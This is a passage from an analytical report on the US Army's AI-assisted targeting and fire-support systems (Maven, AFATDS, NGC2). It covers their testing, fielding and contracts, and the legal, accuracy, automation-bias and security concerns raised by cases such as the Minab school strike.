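One of the drones at Yuma also carried software from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI on video and images from drones and satellites. The Maven Smart System grew out of that effort and seems to have outlasted FIRESTORM. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles, and soldiers tried it in an exercise at the end of each one. At one point soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and the developers adjusted it.

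Maven highlights objects in satellite images for an intelligence analyst to review. The staff then identifies and locates possible targets, removes any it may not lawfully attack, and ranks the rest. The software sends the request to fire up the chain of command for approval and then to a firing unit. Afterward, analysts use it to record the damage. Each exercise series started with simulations and worked up to units firing live rounds at practice targets.

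For Army guns and rocket launchers, the last step almost certainly went through AFATDS, the only tool that could send them a real fire mission before May 2025. A target approved in Maven therefore had to get into AFATDS to reach a launcher digitally. An operator could have typed it in, with the usual delay and risk of error, or Maven could have sent it directly.

The same reasoning applies in combat, but the evidence is thinner. Probasco calls Maven an operational system with a meaningful effect on operations, but leaves out the details of its use because the military still depended on it. Maven also serves aircraft and ships, whose orders don't have to go through AFATDS. Maven's use in an operation therefore doesn't show that AFATDS handled the targets.

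### AXS and AI tools on the same data

FIRESTORM's developers had to build a connection to each new system, so adding 20 in one year was a lot of work. NGC2 is designed differently, with four layers: transport (radios and satellite links), infrastructure (servers and other computers), data, and applications. Sensors put their reports into the shared data layer, and every application, including AI tools and AXS, reads from it.

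The 25th Infantry Division's artillery tried this in Hawaii in February 2026, during the exercise Lightning Surge 2. An AI program combined target data from different sensors, and AXS took the targets from the data layer. The fire direction center used AXS to calculate the aim and sent the missions to M777 howitzers (Bailey (2026), in *Two divisions team up to transform the Army*). A person still decided whether to call for fire. The division also tested whether AFATDS could work through the same data layer, since other forces in the Pacific were still using AFATDS.

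Sergeant Major Kenneth Alexander, the artillery's operations sergeant major, said the new process was "taking out the element of human error." It removes typing errors, but if a sensor or an AI tool reports the wrong location, the error now reaches the gun more directly, because no one has to read the numbers to type them in. Bailey, who writes for the Army office behind NGC2, reports that the prototype greatly shortened the process but gives no times. In the photo captions, one firing is a "rehearsal" and another is a "demonstration."

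### Capstone 6 in the Mojave Desert

Until June 2026 the Army had two competing versions of NGC2, one from Anduril in the 4th Infantry Division and one from Lockheed Martin in the 25th. It then chose Anduril to lead the data layer and planned to have both divisions on the same system by the end of the year (Williams (2026), in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*).

Project Convergence Capstone 6, the largest test so far, followed at Fort Irwin, California, from July 20 to 29. About 10,000 troops took part, most of them American. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* lists Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand as the other participating countries. Participants tried more than 90 technologies against a dedicated opposing force.

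Soldiers told DefenseScoop that they liked seeing one another's locations in real time and found some of the AI applications useful. They also said that equipment overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Terrill reports that Major General Ellis of the 4th Infantry Division called the system "functional but not optimized." Soldiers were also using new drones that weren't connected to NGC2 at the time, so what those drones saw did not go into the shared data automatically.

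These faults matter for fire support because AXS and the AI tools need the network to get their targets. DefenseScoop's reporter spent four days at the exercise, but the article gives no times for fire missions and no error rates for the AI tools. Six years after Yuma, the Army had tried a far larger system in much harder conditions, but it still had not published a measurement comparable to the 20 seconds.

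### Fielding and contracts

The Army began fielding NGC2 in pieces. In September 2026, III Armored Corps in Texas started to receive the transport and infrastructure layers, replacing a network from 2004. An official said the data and application layers would come later (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). AXS is in the application layer, so the corps's artillery was presumably still using AFATDS. I Corps, which is based in Washington State and focuses on the Pacific, was to get all four layers, starting with software in October.

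On September 30 the Army gave Anduril a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion. The base period is worth $162.8 million and covers the data layer for I Corps (Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Two weeks later the Army announced $93.6 million for nine other companies to write applications over one year (Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

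The Army wanted NGC2 across I Corps by the end of fiscal year 2027. Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, who commands the corps, said in October that this would depend on available resources (Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Congress had not yet approved the money, and reports differ on how much the Army requested. Ceder gives $904 million for research, development and scaling, while DefenseScoop reported in July that the request was nearly $4 billion for continued development. The two figures may cover different parts of the program.

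## Concerns about automating the kill chain

The main objection to the Army's plans is that a faster kill chain leaves people less time to notice a mistake. Little is public about FIRESTORM's accuracy, and few critics have written about Project Convergence itself, so most of the evidence comes from other systems, especially the Maven Smart System.

### The case for speed

Slow staff work also gets people killed, because enemy guns that aren't hit in time can fire again from somewhere else. Batteries move soon after firing because those that stay in place can expect return fire within minutes. In the Warfighter exercises, staffs were often too slow to hit enemy guns before they moved.

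Opponents are automating as well. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe Delta, Ukrainian software that puts drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and civilians' reports on one map. Russia is building its own version. Bondar and Mande also call the Russian V2U drone "fully autonomous", although they write elsewhere in the paper that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish. They argue that the United States can't keep up by deliberating.

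Software can also prevent mistakes. AFATDS warns operators about friendly troops near a target, and FIRESTORM keeps two weapons from engaging the same target. People also make terrible errors without AI. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) mentions the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East and wrote in March 2026 that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI can cut work that took hours or days to seconds.

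### Whether approval amounts to control

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on September 16, 2026, that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her argument that the person making the final decision may lack the time, the information or the ability to challenge a recommendation. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists four other witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Massachusetts, but nobody from the Pentagon.

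Psychologists call the underlying problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that flagged problems. Students with the aid caught only 59 percent of the problems it missed, while those without it caught 97 percent of the same problems. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although they knew the gauges were always right.

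In Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force concluded two years later that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Artillery staffs usually have more time to act than Patriot crews, who may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile.

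The extra time depends on how many targets they handle. Probasco gives two figures for Maven that allow a rough calculation. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped that firing units could one day make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

Combining the figures of 20 people and 1,000 decisions an hour is only illustrative, because they come from separate statements, one about exercises and the other about an aim. If all 20 people worked on approvals, they would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. If one person had to approve everything, that would fall to 3.6 seconds.

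The goal of 1,000 targets an hour includes those that the staff dismisses. If a lone approver dismissed 900 of them at one second each, 2,700 seconds would remain for the other 100, or 27 seconds each. That is enough time to look at a picture, but hardly enough to find out how old it is or what the building next door is used for.

The pace in war has so far been slower. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That is about 42 an hour, shared among many staffs, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets in advance.

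Supporters of the software can reasonably argue that much of the time in a fire mission goes to retyping, phone calls and waiting, so a staff that saves eight minutes on those tasks could use two of those minutes to look more closely at the target. The commander decides whether to use the time that way. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who also testified in September, told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If so, commanders are using the time they save to pursue more targets. Without figures on how operators at Yuma handled FIRESTORM's recommendations, it's impossible to tell how much their approval meant.

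### When the target is wrong

An artillery computer can accurately calculate the aim for a wrong location. AFATDS checks a target against the no-fire areas on its map, but it can't warn about a school that nobody has entered. More accurate weapons don't solve this problem, since a guided shell goes to the coordinates it has.

Some data exist on how often Maven gets the first step wrong. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The same article quotes a complaint from Ukraine that automatic targeting catches fewer than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

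These figures are at least two years old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since, so they are a poor guide to Maven's current accuracy. The drop in accuracy in bad conditions is probably the more lasting problem. A program trained mostly on clear pictures of tanks will do worse on tanks under snow or camouflage netting, and an enemy has good reason to use netting. There is less evidence about the Army's own tools, because the Army released no error rates from Yuma.

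Jesse Crifasi, a retired targeting officer of the 82nd Airborne Division, discusses these limits in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The article is one of the few critical pieces to name Project Convergence, though only in passing, as an exercise "eager to showcase" AI. Crifasi wants the Army to use AI in targeting and draws on a study that tested eight methods. The study rejected random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, because their answers could not be explained, and naïve Bayes because it treated speed, altitude and heading as unrelated.

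A commander who can't find out why software picked a building has little basis for overruling it. Crifasi calls unexplainable software a "legal showstopper", which goes a little too far, because the law applies to the commander's decision and doesn't require the software to be explainable. FIRESTORM may be fairly easy to explain, since an operator can in principle follow a single decision tree from question to question, but its machine-learning part may be much harder to follow.

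Crifasi's remedy is for Army doctrine to specify the points at which a person must intervene. The article also lists time as the most compelling measure of AI's effectiveness in targeting. The Army used the same measure at Yuma, but by that measure a wrong target processed in 20 seconds is a success.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian deaths, though some people hope it will do so by making strikes more accurate. The article's headline links the introduction of AI to increased civilian harm, but harm can rise for other reasons, such as a change in the rules for strikes.

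### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. A UN fact-finding mission attributed it to the United States and reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. American military investigators also reached the preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible, according to officials cited in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target.

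The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late October, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. They largely agree that the military relied on outdated information about the site. The military is also known to have used Maven in the campaign. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons.

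Maven's role in this strike is still an allegation. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg, according to EconoTimes's summary, that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among its recommended targets. They also said that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, which would be an example of automation bias in a real war. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that a person made the final call, but this was his opinion rather than a finding.

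Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was part of Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times text in the Oman Observer, says Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets.

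Press reports give two explanations for why nobody caught the error. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems didn't exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true of different warnings, but they call for different remedies. Better software could have brought the note to someone's attention, but it would do little to stop officials from ignoring warnings they had seen.

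Other human decisions also contributed. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and it linked their absence to staff cuts. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically scaled back the Pentagon office responsible for preventing such strikes.

On this evidence, Maven probably passed on an error that was already in the records. A closely similar error led to the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade, before such tools existed. American planners had the right street address for their intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, but placed it on the map where the embassy stood, and their databases still showed the embassy at its old location. Targeting was faster by the time of Minab. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and planners might otherwise have spent some of those hours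 checking the targets.

None of this is evidence about AFATDS or FIRESTORM. The missiles were Tomahawks, which the Navy usually fires from ships, and no public account connects either Army system to the strike.

### Directive 3000.09 and the law of war

The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian buildings, and to aim only at military targets. An attacker must also take feasible precautions, which include verifying the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Even against a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties fall on people, whatever software they use.

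"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available to the commander at the time. An artillery officer whose troops are under fire can do less checking than a planner with weeks to prepare. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence in Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. AI tools may make the duty to take precautions stricter, because it's hard to argue that checking a recent satellite image wasn't feasible if software can bring one up in seconds.

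The Pentagon's main rule on automated weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The military must test them under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and operators must be able to understand the controls. Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and most of them also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

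The directive is a poor fit for software that only recommends targets. It covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to FIRESTORM or Maven if they count as ordinary staff software. If FIRESTORM counts as part of the gun it is connected to, the combination is presumably semi-autonomous, because a person still chooses the target. It would then need the tests and clear controls, but not the senior approvals, from which semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The directive also excludes unguided munitions, and most howitzer shells are unguided.

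A harder case is the AFATDS setting from the 1990s that lets some missions go to the guns without review. For those missions, the software picks the individual target, which the firing crew can't see.

Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets without an operator. That would include a fully automatic version of FIRESTORM or AFATDS, but not FIRESTORM as the Army used it at Yuma, where a person approved each shot. Their proposal therefore doesn't address the problem Mysyshyn described, in which a person approves without really deciding.

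On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by early September. No new version seems to have appeared by the September 16 hearing, when Oliverio's article still described the 2023 text as in force.

Congress is considering its own law. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, told the armed services committees in June that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft defense bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also set up a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain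 whether the Senate's rules would become law.

Records might matter most for fire support, because after a bad strike investigators need to know who approved it and what was on that person's screen. The web version of AFATDS already had a weakness in its records in 2016 because it lacked digital signatures.

### Security and the network

Every tool in the chain also depends on trustworthy data. On September 5, 2025, nine days before the first Ivy Sting exercise, the Army's chief technology officer signed a memo that rated the NGC2 prototype "very high risk". Reuters reported the memo that October in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo says*. According to the memo, the Army could not control who saw what, monitor users' activity, or verify that the software was secure. Any authorized user could reach all the data and applications, regardless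 of clearance. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed review.

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of the normal process of finding and fixing weaknesses. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Army officials later said they had dealt with the critical problems. That is plausible for an early prototype under rapid development, though the evidence for the repairs seems to come from the Army and the company themselves.

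The memo was about NGC2, not AFATDS or FIRESTORM, but AXS gets its targets from NGC2's shared data. An intruder who could change a coordinate there, or move the marker for a friendly patrol, might send shells to the wrong place. If the system kept no log, investigators might never find out how. AFATDS has its own security problems, but people often retype data between it and other programs, so they have a chance to notice a strange number.

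The network can also fail, as it did fairly often at Capstone 6, and an enemy would try to jam it. Artillery units can then go back to voice radio, paper charts and hand calculation, as long as their soldiers still know how. Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton proposed a section of the Senate committee's draft bill that would have the Pentagon study whether the use of AI is eroding such skills.
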